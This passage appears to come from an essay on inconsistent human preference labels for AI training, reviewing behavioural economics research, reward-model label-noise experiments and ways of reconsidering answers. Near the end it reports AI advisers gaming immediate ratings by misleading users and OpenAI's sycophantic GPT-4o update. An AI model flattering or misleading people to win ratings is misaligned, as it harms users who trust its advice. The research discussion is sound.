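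This left open whether people's preferences ran in circles or whether pricing distorted them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated the two by adding a fixed sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. They are then offered a choice between each bet and $5. If they take the $5 instead of the long shot, the $6 price was too high. If they prefer the safe bet to $5, the $3.80 price was too low. But if they prefer the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, their preferences run in a circle, because they chose the safe bet over the long shot.

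Only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone, and most of the others came from both overpricing the long shot and underpricing the safe bet. Some economists had suspected that the usual way of paying participants caused the reversals, because under certain theories of choice it can make misstating a price worthwhile. Tversky and colleagues used a payment rule that depended only on which bet a participant priced higher, and the reversals remained.

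They attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to whatever is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people setting one give more weight to the dollars they could win. Economists have since asked people to value bets in probabilities instead, and found that this change, together with some randomness in people's choices, could account for the reversals. If the same happens with text, Ruth would give more weight to the number of facts in a draft when she scores it for completeness than when she chooses which draft to send.

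### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

When preferences reverse, the developer can at least find the contradiction. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, describe a case where the answers are consistent with each other but still depend on an arbitrary detail of how the questions were asked. They showed business students products such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it.

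The digits carry no information about wine. Yet, according to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, students whose numbers fell in the bottom fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, and those in the top fifth priced it at $27.91. The students' valuations still responded sensibly to obvious differences in quality and quantity, so anyone who saw only one student's prices would have thought that they came from stable preferences.

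Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) ran similar experiments and found only very weak effects of random numbers on the prices people gave for ordinary goods. The size of the effect is therefore in doubt, but the weakness it exposes in consistency checks doesn't depend on its size.

Ruth still hasn't worked out how large a cost has to be for the assistant to mention it at the start of a message. Suppose the developer asks whether £100 is large before asking for her threshold. The first column below gives her answers, and the second gives what she would have said if the developer had started from £350. The figures are invented.

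| Kind of treatment | Threshold after starting from £100 | Threshold after starting from £350 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine care | £120 | £240 |
| Planned operation | £150 | £300 |
| Emergency operation | £200 | £400 |

In both columns, Ruth sets her lowest threshold for routine care, where owners don't expect a big bill, and sets her emergency threshold two-thirds higher. The developer can reasonably learn that pattern from her. But the level of her thresholds comes from the developer's own question, and it matters because many of the clinic's treatments cost about this much. If the developer asked Ruth again, she might well remember her thresholds and repeat them.

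As with the order of arguments, the developer can test for this by giving different vets different starting numbers. If vets who start from higher numbers set higher thresholds, the developer should base the threshold on something else, such as the bills that owners have complained about.

### Constructed or discovered preferences

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic took reversals as a sign that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, a person may have had no preference before the question for the price or the choice to distort. Constructing preferences this way isn't necessarily foolish. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested that people's shortcuts may save effort and usually lead to results not far from the best.

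Plott disagreed, and in a 1996 paper he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but don't know them well at first. On his account, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively, and practice, feedback and incentives gradually make their answers match their preferences. Pricing a lottery ticket is unfamiliar to most students, so their mistakes wouldn't show that they lack preferences.

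Money alone didn't remove the reversals in Plott's own experiment with Grether, and neither money nor three rounds of answers removed them in Lichtenstein and Slovic's. But James Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid for the same bets in repeated auctions, with the results shown after each round. After five rounds, most people's bids agreed with their choices. This supports Plott, but Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that bids in repeated auctions tend to drift towards the prices people saw in earlier rounds, so people's answers could come to agree because the market had given everyone the same starting number. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with a product did not reduce the effect of arbitrary numbers, and that market forces did not necessarily reduce it.

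Slovic's view is the safer assumption for labelling. Plott's hypothesis depends on people getting feedback, and labellers seldom get any. A vet who rates drafts for an afternoon never learns how an owner reacted to the message, so more rating mostly gives her practice at rating.

The developer could start one group of vets on comparing drafts and another on scoring them, then supply the feedback by showing both groups owners' reactions over several weeks. If the two groups ended up favouring the same drafts, Plott might be right, or the owners' reactions might have taught both groups the same new preference. Either way, the form of the question would no longer matter, which is what the developer needs. If the groups still favoured different drafts, the developer would have to choose a form and be able to defend the choice.

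### Inconsistent scores in AI training data

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to AI training data. They sort answers into four types, each with its own test and remedy.

| Type of answer | Test | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Ask the identical question later and look for large swings where there is little to prefer | Discard or downweight it |
| Constructed preference | Ask for the same thing in other words and see whether the answer follows the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
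| Measurement artifact, such as a misread task | Change the order, and include replies that have plainly failed | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference, which may be only partly formed | Check that it passes the other tests and fits the person's answers on related questions | Train on it |

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they appear in the table. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can produce the same swings in answers, so Ghafouri and colleagues rely partly on content to tell them apart. If nobody could plausibly care about the difference, they call the answer a non-attitude. Finding labellers who consistently misread a term such as "helpful" takes interviews or comparisons between groups.

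Ghafouri and colleagues tested two datasets. In PRISM, people scored replies from AI systems, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful various requests were, both on a 100-point scale. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They counted a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% of those in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

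Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical replies, and people may reasonably give different scores to different replies to the same prompt. The PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers said that one request was worse than the other and deserved a higher score.

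When the prompt, reply and AI model all had to match, 44 cases remained in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unformed preference. The greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 is the clearest non-attitude. Their example of a constructed preference is one person's scores of 87 and then 54 for a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. In one of the measurement artifacts, one person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message.

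These cases can't show how common each type is among answers in general, because the researchers selected only cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages were non-attitudes, but the definition of a non-attitude largely guarantees that. People in PRISM often scored several replies side by side, so the greeting's score of 10 may mean only that another greeting looked better.

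The test of wording used the three pairs of requests in PluriHarms that the researchers judged equivalent. Across these pairs, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

| Pair of equivalent requests | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
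|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Large differences were about equally common for the reactor and the app, but they would affect training differently. For the app, people moved in both directions and the averages hardly changed, so the differences would cancel out across many people. For the reactor, one wording lowered the average by 15 points, and collecting more answers to that wording would still give the lower average.

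People sometimes change their scores even when the wording stays the same, so Ghafouri and colleagues go too far in attributing any difference on an equivalent pair to its wording. Nobody in PluriHarms scored an identical prompt twice, so the ordinary rate of change is unknown and can't be subtracted from the 16.7%. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might see a difference between a prompt about one chief executive's education and one about the education of senior executives in general.

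Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent labellers reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but they use "inconsistent" in a different sense. They compared how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random groups of prompts that the person had scored. Someone who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others are terrible would look inconsistent on this measure, although the scores might reflect a careful distinction.

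The 18.6% figure also seems too high. In the researchers' simulation, which drew five people at a time, using only the more consistent half of the labellers reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the 11 prompts where using only the less consistent half reversed the verdict, but those reversals don't result from removing inconsistent people.

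The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. A developer who removed the less consistent half would therefore get a stricter training target, and might mistake a change in whose views count for an improvement in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting answers by consistency produces a better reward model.

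They also answer the objection that people were simply not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies depend on wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks. Inattention is therefore less likely to explain all the inconsistencies, though someone can pass a check and misread the next prompt. They accept that human feedback may matter less as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers, but note that people still judge what is safe or acceptable. They also grant that the problem may be less common in other datasets.

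They estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Testing a second wording needs no extra labels if half the labellers see each version. They also estimate that writing 1,000 pairs of wordings would take two to four hours, which is hard to believe because it allows less than 15 seconds a pair.

### When people don't notice a swapped choice

If people construct their preferences as they answer, they may not reliably retain them afterwards. Psychologists have tested this by secretly swapping what people chose for something else. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and most then explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

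In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of AI replies and pick the better reply in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed only one reply. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice. People noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

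A missed swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. To report a swap, a person has to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they picked moments earlier and be willing to tell the researchers that their page is wrong. Ruth could have a good reason for preferring one draft and still forget which one she picked, or be unwilling to speak up. In 34.5% of the swaps, people missed the change but gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen. In another 21%, their reasons fitted the substituted reply, and in 35.5% they were too vague to fit either one. AI models did the initial sorting, so these shares are approximate, but many people seem to have still had a reason for their first choice.

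The 91% figure is also not an error rate for training data, because in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the replies and the developer records the click the person actually made. A better test of the original choice would be to show both replies again later and see whether people who missed the swap still choose the same one. Wu leaves this kind of repeat test for future research.

Choice blindness does weaken the written reasons that developers like to collect as evidence for each answer. People can give a fluent reason for a choice they never made, so a good explanation from Ruth doesn't prove that she had the preference before she explained it. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people's later choices and voting intentions shifted towards the answers that researchers had substituted, so a developer should not run such swaps on people whose answers it intends to train on. People noticed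 more of the swaps (between a third and a half) when researchers reversed their moral views, so Ruth may be more likely to notice a change in how the assistant gives a prognosis than in how it signs off.

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the model's scores for the chosen and the rejected reply. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the margin in a small model, and reversing about 33% halved it in a larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the chosen reply higher, barely changed. In the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 2.5 points with 20%.

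The Bradley-Terry formula shows how both can happen. Suppose people choose reply A over reply B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 2.94. If 16% of the labels are wrong, A wins only about 81% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap that fits them is 1.42. The model's preference for A is about half as strong, but it still ranks A above B, so accuracy doesn't change. A developer who measures only accuracy will miss this loss, which matters whenever a small gain on one quality must be weighed against a large gain on another.

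Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to each prompt. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, even though each model's own scores kept rising. With half the labels reversed, the improvement disappeared, as it should when the labels carry no information. Wu used a model trained on the original labels to judge the picks, and this probably favoured reward models with similar training.

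Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and did much more harm than reversing the 30% with the largest margins. People waver most on close calls, but their wavering should do less harm than this, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. Someone who wavers would reverse about half of them at most, which adds noise without teaching the model the opposite preference.

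Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 models, most from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the reply they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake when Wu included their earlier reasoning. Without it, one model's rate of accepting the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Telling the models that the other reply was much better persuaded most of them about 90% of the time.

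### A short test of the question's form

To find out whether the form of the question is producing the answers, a developer can change one part of it at a time.

1. Write a second wording that asks for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as a fair pair, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", which adds a requirement. Several people who won't take the test should check each pair.
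2. Swap the positions of the two drafts and leave the wording alone.
3. Turn comparisons into separate scores, or scores into comparisons. If the question mentions a number, change the number or leave it out.
4. Repeat some questions unchanged after the same interval, to learn how often answers change anyway.
5. Before looking at the results, decide which changes would alter what the AI does.

Suppose 12 vets each answer 80 comparisons, then answer them again two weeks later, with 20 in each of four forms. That makes 240 repeated questions per form. The developer has decided that a change matters if it would affect whether an owner learns the prognosis, the survival odds or the cost.

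| Form of the second question | Changed answers | Moved towards the longer draft | Changes that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| New wording | 29 | 15 | 9 |
| Positions swapped | 26 | 12 | 8 |
| Separate scores | 60 | 48 | 22 |

In these invented results, the new wording and the swapped positions make little difference, so the developer can ignore them for this kind of question. Scoring the drafts separately changes many more answers, mostly in favour of the longer draft. The developer should check that scoring isn't simply noisier, and that most of the changes don't come from one or two vets. Even if the pattern holds, 38 of the 60 changes affect only tone or length, and for those the developer can use either answer.

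For the other 22, the developer has to decide which form to trust. An owner reads one message without seeing the alternative, which is a reason to trust the separate scores. Comparisons make it easier to notice what a draft leaves out, which may matter more when the missing item is the prognosis. If neither reason is clearly stronger for a particular message, the preference isn't settled, and the developer should show the vet both of her answers before training on either.

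## Letting the person reconsider, and seeing whether the answers converge

If a vet chose the short draft but gave the long one a higher score, the developer can show her that her choice and score conflict and ask what she thinks now. Her reply is a reconsidered choice, which is a choice someone makes after seeing that their earlier answers conflict and getting the chance to revise or keep them. It deserves more weight than her earlier answers if she thought about the conflict, but not if she only wanted to look consistent. Most of the evidence comes from economists, who have argued for decades over whether people who choose inconsistently between gambles are making mistakes.

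### The procedure

1. Collect all the answers before discussing any of them.
2. Find the answers that conflict. Two forms of one question may have produced different choices, or the choices may be intransitive, which means that they run in a circle: A over B, B over C and C over A.
3. Show the conflicting answers on one screen and ask whether the situations differ enough to justify different answers.
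4. Let the person change either answer, both or neither, and let them say that they have no preference.
5. Mix in control pairs, whose answers already agree, and ask the same thing about them. This shows how often the person changes an answer merely because someone has brought it up.
6. Ask some of the conflicting questions again separately, without mentioning the conflict.
7. Check whether the revisions have created new conflicts, and repeat until the person revises conflicting answers no more often than the controls.

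Asking some questions again separately matters because many conflicts disappear without any reflection. Suppose two of Ruth's answers to the same question differ by chance 23% of the time, the average in Jenke and King's surveys. If she answered every conflicting pair again, about 77% of the new pairs would agree, even if she had learned nothing.

People can also seem to converge on each other when the cases they reconsider were chosen because they disagreed. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity four months after first scoring them. They had agreed poorly on these texts the first time, but their new scores correlated at 0.68, more closely than either person's new scores matched their own old ones. However, the researchers had picked 220 of the texts because the original scores were far apart,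 so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

### Students reconsider their retirement plans

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball ran most of this procedure with 596 Cornell University students in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020). They invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came.

The students made imaginary choices about investing for retirement, where each outcome was a yearly amount to live on from age 65. All the choices came from one decision tree. At 35, a student picks a safe investment or a risky one, and anyone who picks the risky one chooses between safe and risky again at 50. The researchers showed parts of this tree in seven ways. For example, one screen presented two plans as a series of gambles, and another showed the same plans with the final odds already worked out. Under each of six principles, a student's choice should be the same in two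 of the seven presentations.

When a student's choices differed between two presentations, the computer showed both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify that. Students could apply either choice to both situations, keep their choices or swap them. If their choices formed a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, they could rank the options or decline to. About half of the pairs they saw were controls. Each session had four rounds, two for differences between presentations and two for circles.

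The 237 students who attended both sessions made their answers consistent in 46.0% of conflicts, but changed only 1.9% of the control pairs.

| Share of possible cases | Start of first session | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between presentations, all six principles | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| The same gamble in stages or with the odds worked out | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| The same later choice with or without the earlier one | 13.9% | 14.2% |
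| Intransitive choices | 38.1% | 5.3% |

The share of students with no conflicts between presentations rose from 4.0% at the start to 33.8% by the end. A small group accounted for most of the remaining conflicts.

The fall in intransitive choices is less impressive than it looks, because once a student agreed to rank the options, the computer changed the earlier choices to match, and any ranking would remove the circle. The students' fresh answers in the second session are better evidence. Out of a possible three circles, students had an average of 1.1 at the start of the first session, 0.1 at the end, and 0.8 when the second session began, so less than a third of the improvement had lasted. Most students saw different sums of money the second time, so the comparison measures whether they had become more consistent in general, not whether they remembered particular answers.

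Reflection did not bring students' choices into line with what Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual choices, the principle that a student's choices at 50 should be the same whether or not the student also had to choose at 35. One explanation is that turning down a safe investment changes what later feels like a gain or a loss. The researchers modelled this and predicted that students would take more risks after turning it down, but about as many became more cautious as took more risks. Some students may still have had good reasons for choosing differently. Ruth might likewise want a different message for an owner who has already refused a referral than for one who hasn't, and a developer who insisted on the same message for both would lose that distinction.

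The students' explanations help with the other conflicts. When they left a conflict alone, 57% of their explanations were that the situations really differed, and 25% were that some of the options were equally good. When they changed an answer, 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principle, which is reasonable for their purposes. A developer should distinguish between them, because in the second case its own questions helped create the preference it is about to train on.

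Benjamin and colleagues also checked whether students tended to revise towards the answers they gave in the simpler presentations. The students did not, and no single presentation predicted what they would choose on reflection. A developer therefore can't skip this procedure by asking the simplest form of the question and assuming that people would eventually settle on the answer they gave to it.

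### Fixing the choice or giving up the principle

Ruth's choices may also conflict with a principle she accepts, such as telling owners about a large cost at the start. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied such conflicts with 110 people, mostly students. They offered participants six standard rules that would make some choices for them, and six opposite rules as controls. Under one standard rule, if a participant picked A over B and B over C, A would be picked over C.

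Participants adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 10% of the time. They then chose between gambles that tend to make people break the standard rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't (30% and 24%). Ruth's endorsement of a principle would therefore be weak evidence that her choices follow it.

The researchers then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices. In 47% of the 468 conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule. They gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict as it was in 37%. In the few remaining cases, they changed both or made a change that did not resolve the conflict.

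| Rule | Changed the choice | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing a rejected option changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| No circles | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing a part that both gambles share changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both gambles with the same third one changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with better odds of a higher prize, whatever the prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |

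In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data. The original analysis gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to rules with many test questions, and it treated one person's answers as independent of each other. After correcting for this as far as the data allowed, they found that people were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite in only two of the six cases, the rule against circles and the rule about removing a rejected option.

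This doesn't show that people reject the other four rules. Participants rarely adopted the opposite rules, so the data contain few conflicts with them. For the rule of making the same choice every time, there were only seven conflicts with its opposite, too few for a fair test to find much. The evidence on mixing is stronger, because Nielsen and Rehbeck tested that rule again online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate.

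Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing a rejected option. On average, people fixed 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite, compared with about 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. People again fixed violations of the rule more often than violations of its opposite, but this time they left most of both unfixed. Of the online participants, 51% had also adopted the opposite rule, which suggests that many were agreeing with whatever rule the researchers showed them.

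Arguments can change people's choices a lot without making them any more consistent as a group. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the sure-thing principle, under which a choice should not depend on outcomes that are the same for every option. If 75 of the 100 tickets in a lottery pay the same under both options, a person following the principle ignores those 75. The economist Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to play safe when those tickets pay a good prize, because the safe option then guarantees a win, and to gamble when they pay nothing. Slovic and Tversky gave people an argument against the choices they had made, then let them choose again. Many still broke the principle, but the study had only 29 participants and used imaginary money.

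Bayle and colleagues cite a larger replication, in which 147 people could win real money. The number who broke the principle hardly changed, from 60 before the arguments to 61 afterwards, but 44% of the participants changed sides, with 32 switching to following it and 33 to breaking it. Before the arguments, people had broken the principle in both directions about equally often, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed the pattern that Allais defended.

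Each person saw only the argument against their own choice, so the replication can't show what they would have chosen after weighing both arguments. It does show that it would be unwise to treat someone's answer as final just because they changed it after hearing one good argument.

### Pressure to be consistent

People may revise an answer to please whoever is asking. The controls in the retirement study rule out one form of this, because students almost never changed an answer merely because the computer brought it up. But the control screens didn't point out a contradiction, so they put no pressure on students to be consistent. Benjamin and colleagues admit that the wording they used to point out contradictions may have added such pressure. They wrote that a student had chosen one option in one question "but" the other elsewhere, and they now recommend "and". Matching options also had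 the same letters on both screens, which hinted at the expected answer.

The online result for the mixing rule is more worrying, because people changed their choices to fit the rule as often as they changed them to fit its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave these participants puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the mixing rule (36% and 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Some of the people who revise may be deferring to the rule.

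Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment to reduce this pressure. They called the rules "choice assistants" and dropped the opposite rules, which may have made the standard ones look good by comparison. They also made the reasons for breaking a rule easier to see, and let all 237 participants revisit every choice, whether or not it broke a rule.

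In one of their questions, gambles A and B both offer a 20% chance of €30. A also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for B, so A is better under the rule about better odds. But on 20 of the 100 possible draws, A pays nothing and B pays €30, so someone who hates missing out might prefer B.

About a quarter of the cases were violations that the researchers could clearly classify, 70% as intentional and 30% as mistakes. The difference from the earlier study isn't due only to the statistical method, because Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) report in an earlier version of the paper, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, that the result also holds under Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of analysis.

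However, the 70% probably includes some people who didn't break a rule on purpose. Someone who never adopted a rule, broke it and then changed nothing is counted as having broken it deliberately, but a bored participant could do the same. Nielsen and Rehbeck found some signs of fatigue. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where refusing a rule cost a dollar, that share rose from 33% to 65%. A developer who stops when the person makes no more revisions should therefore try again on another day, in case the person had only lost patience.

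Presenting Ruth with a false conflict is a good way to test whether she revises her answers out of politeness. The developer could show her the messages she wrote about a dying dog and a broken claw, point out that one is gentle and the other blunt, and ask whether they should match. If she makes them match, she is probably going along with the question. The developer could also offer to undo revisions she has already made, as Benjamin and colleagues suggest.

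A choice that survives all this may still be a poor one. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, point out that failing a test for faulty choices can justify setting a choice aside, but passing shows only that the choice lacks the fault the test looks for. They also found that people who report low confidence often don't think they could have chosen better. These people may be unsure how things will turn out, or nearly indifferent between the options. If Ruth says she is unsure about her revised answer, the developer should ask whether she doubts the message or the dog's chances.

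### Consistent each time, but not the same each time

Suppose Ruth has 20 conflicts to resolve between short and long drafts. On Monday she picks the short draft every time because she is busy. Two weeks later she sees the same conflicts again and picks the long draft every time. Her answers are consistent within each session, but the developer still doesn't know what she wants.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for this by comparing students' answers across the two sessions. Initial answers matched 68.1% of the time, and reconsidered answers matched 72.2%. Among students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, which is the fairer comparison, the rates were 72.5% and 77.7%. Mismatches between sessions therefore fell by about a fifth, while conflicts within the set of answers had fallen by nearly two-thirds. The students' answers were converging slowly, and after eight rounds they still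 did not fully match across sessions.

The researchers also estimate that random error in the students' choices fell by about 70%. For this estimate, they assume that every student's real preferences obey the standard theory of choice, so it counts any considered departure from the theory as error and can't show that it was one.

Even if the answers matched perfectly between sessions, they could still depend on the order of the arguments, as the two Ruths' final views did. Detecting this requires a stronger test, in which the developer gives two random groups of vets the arguments in different orders. Both groups should hear all the arguments, and the developer should then wait a week or two before asking for final answers, because the last argument may still be fresh in people's minds at first.

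The test needs a fair number of people. If 50% of vets who hear one order want the odds at the start of the message, compared with 70% of those who hear the other order, the developer needs about 93 vets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 50% and 80%, about 39 in each group would give the same chance. With ten vets per group, the developer would probably miss either difference.

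The gamble experiments weren't designed to test this, but psychologists have tested it in simpler experiments since the 1950s. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) had people read both sides of a lawsuit and varied which side came first. When people read the two sides back to back and gave their opinion a week later, the side they read first had the advantage. When they read the sides a week apart and gave their opinion right after the second, the second side had the advantage.

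Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) found something similar with political messages. Opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together, but when days or weeks passed between them, most people favoured the more recent one. People who had thought carefully about the earlier message tended to stick with it. Like the two Ruths, they would give steady answers that depended on what they happened to hear first.

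Expertise doesn't seem to prevent these effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics moral dilemmas in different orders, and the order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as the other academics'. The effect was no smaller when people were made to pause and consider other versions of the case, or when they already had a stable opinion.

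All these experiments stop after people have been through the material once. Several more rounds of reconsideration might bring the groups' views together, and an experiment that combined those rounds with different orders of the material would be very useful. Until someone runs one, a developer has no good reason to assume that people who have reconsidered would have reached the same view by another route.

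### New information, time and other people

Even a small amount of information can have lasting effects. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) had people read a newspaper opinion piece and found that it moved their views on the issue by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect was still there a month later. But an opinion piece argues for one side, so the change could last even if readers never considered the other. If Ruth reads only letters from owners who wanted more detail, she may still favour long drafts a month later.

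Time to think has less effect by itself. In a study by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, people made 25 risky choices twice and then could revise some of them. Benjamin and colleagues report that a score for consistency with the standard theory rose from 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, though people could have improved further if they could have revised every choice. Having people write down their reasons before choosing has had mixed results. In one experiment, it removed the effect of describing outcomes as lives lost rather than lives saved. In three others, it only reduced the effect of how the researchers described the choice.

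Group discussion can change more, partly because people hear things they would not have thought of. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issues in moderated small groups and put questions to experts, then survey them again. James Fishkin and colleagues did this in 2019 with more than 500 American voters over a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. A year later, the participants still differed from a control group in how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, so it isn't evidence that participants kept their new views on each proposal.

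An earlier deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, gives a better idea of which views discussion changes. Half the participants discussed a plan to expand the local airport and then how towns should share tax revenue, while the other half discussed them in the reverse order. This let Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) compare people who had discussed a topic with attendees who had not discussed it yet. Discussion had little effect on views about the airport, which was already a big local controversy. It had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had considered.

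This suggests that developers should save group discussion for questions that are new to people. A group of vets could usefully discuss how an AI assistant should mention survival odds, but they have probably heard all the arguments about charging for missed appointments. Each vet should record her answer privately before and after the discussion. Otherwise the developer can't distinguish agreement from deference to the most senior vet.

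### Asking again after the consequences

All these methods ask people to judge an option before they have experienced it. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues argue that this is especially a problem when an AI gives advice. People rate the advice by how well they expect it to turn out, and the AI can raise their expectations without improving the outcome. A shopping assistant might earn a high rating by saying that a television has the feature a customer wants when it doesn't.

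Their remedy is to delay the rating until the person has seen what happened, or a simulation of it. They tested this with AI advisers for shopping, restaurants and online courses. Advisers trained on immediate ratings learned to satisfy people at the time while serving them badly, and those trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome served their users substantially better. Simulation makes the method practical, but it works only as well as the simulated outcomes match real ones, so Ruth would learn nothing from a simulated pet owner who takes every message calmly.

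Hindsight can also bias people's judgment. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) showed that people judge the same decision more harshly when they learn it turned out badly, even if the decision-maker could not have known. Ruth might fault a good message because the dog died the next day.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can go wrong with immediate ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly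 off. It later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI blames a combination of changes, so the case doesn't prove that the thumbs-up ratings alone would have caused the problem. Those ratings may well have been sincere, and users might have given the same ones a minute later. Repeating or rewording the question would not have revealed that they might feel differently after acting on the advice.

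Ruth's developer could easily get this kind of feedback by showing her a random sample of sent messages again after the owners have replied. The sample should include good and bad outcomes in the proportions they occurred, so that one furious owner doesn't outweigh twenty grateful ones.

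## Setting a rule for when to stop asking

Unless the developer writes a stopping rule before asking Ruth the first question, it may keep repeating these tests indefinitely or stop when her answers happen to look consistent. Researchers in decision support and robotics have developed several such rules, which differ in what they guarantee about the developer's final choice.

### Stopping when the worst case is tolerable

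Craig Boutilier and colleagues based their rule on regret, the value a person loses when the developer chooses one option and another would have suited them better. For each option, the developer works out the largest regret possible under any set of preferences that fits the person's answers so far. It favours the option whose largest regret is smallest. That amount is the minimax regret, and the developer stops asking once it falls below a tolerance.

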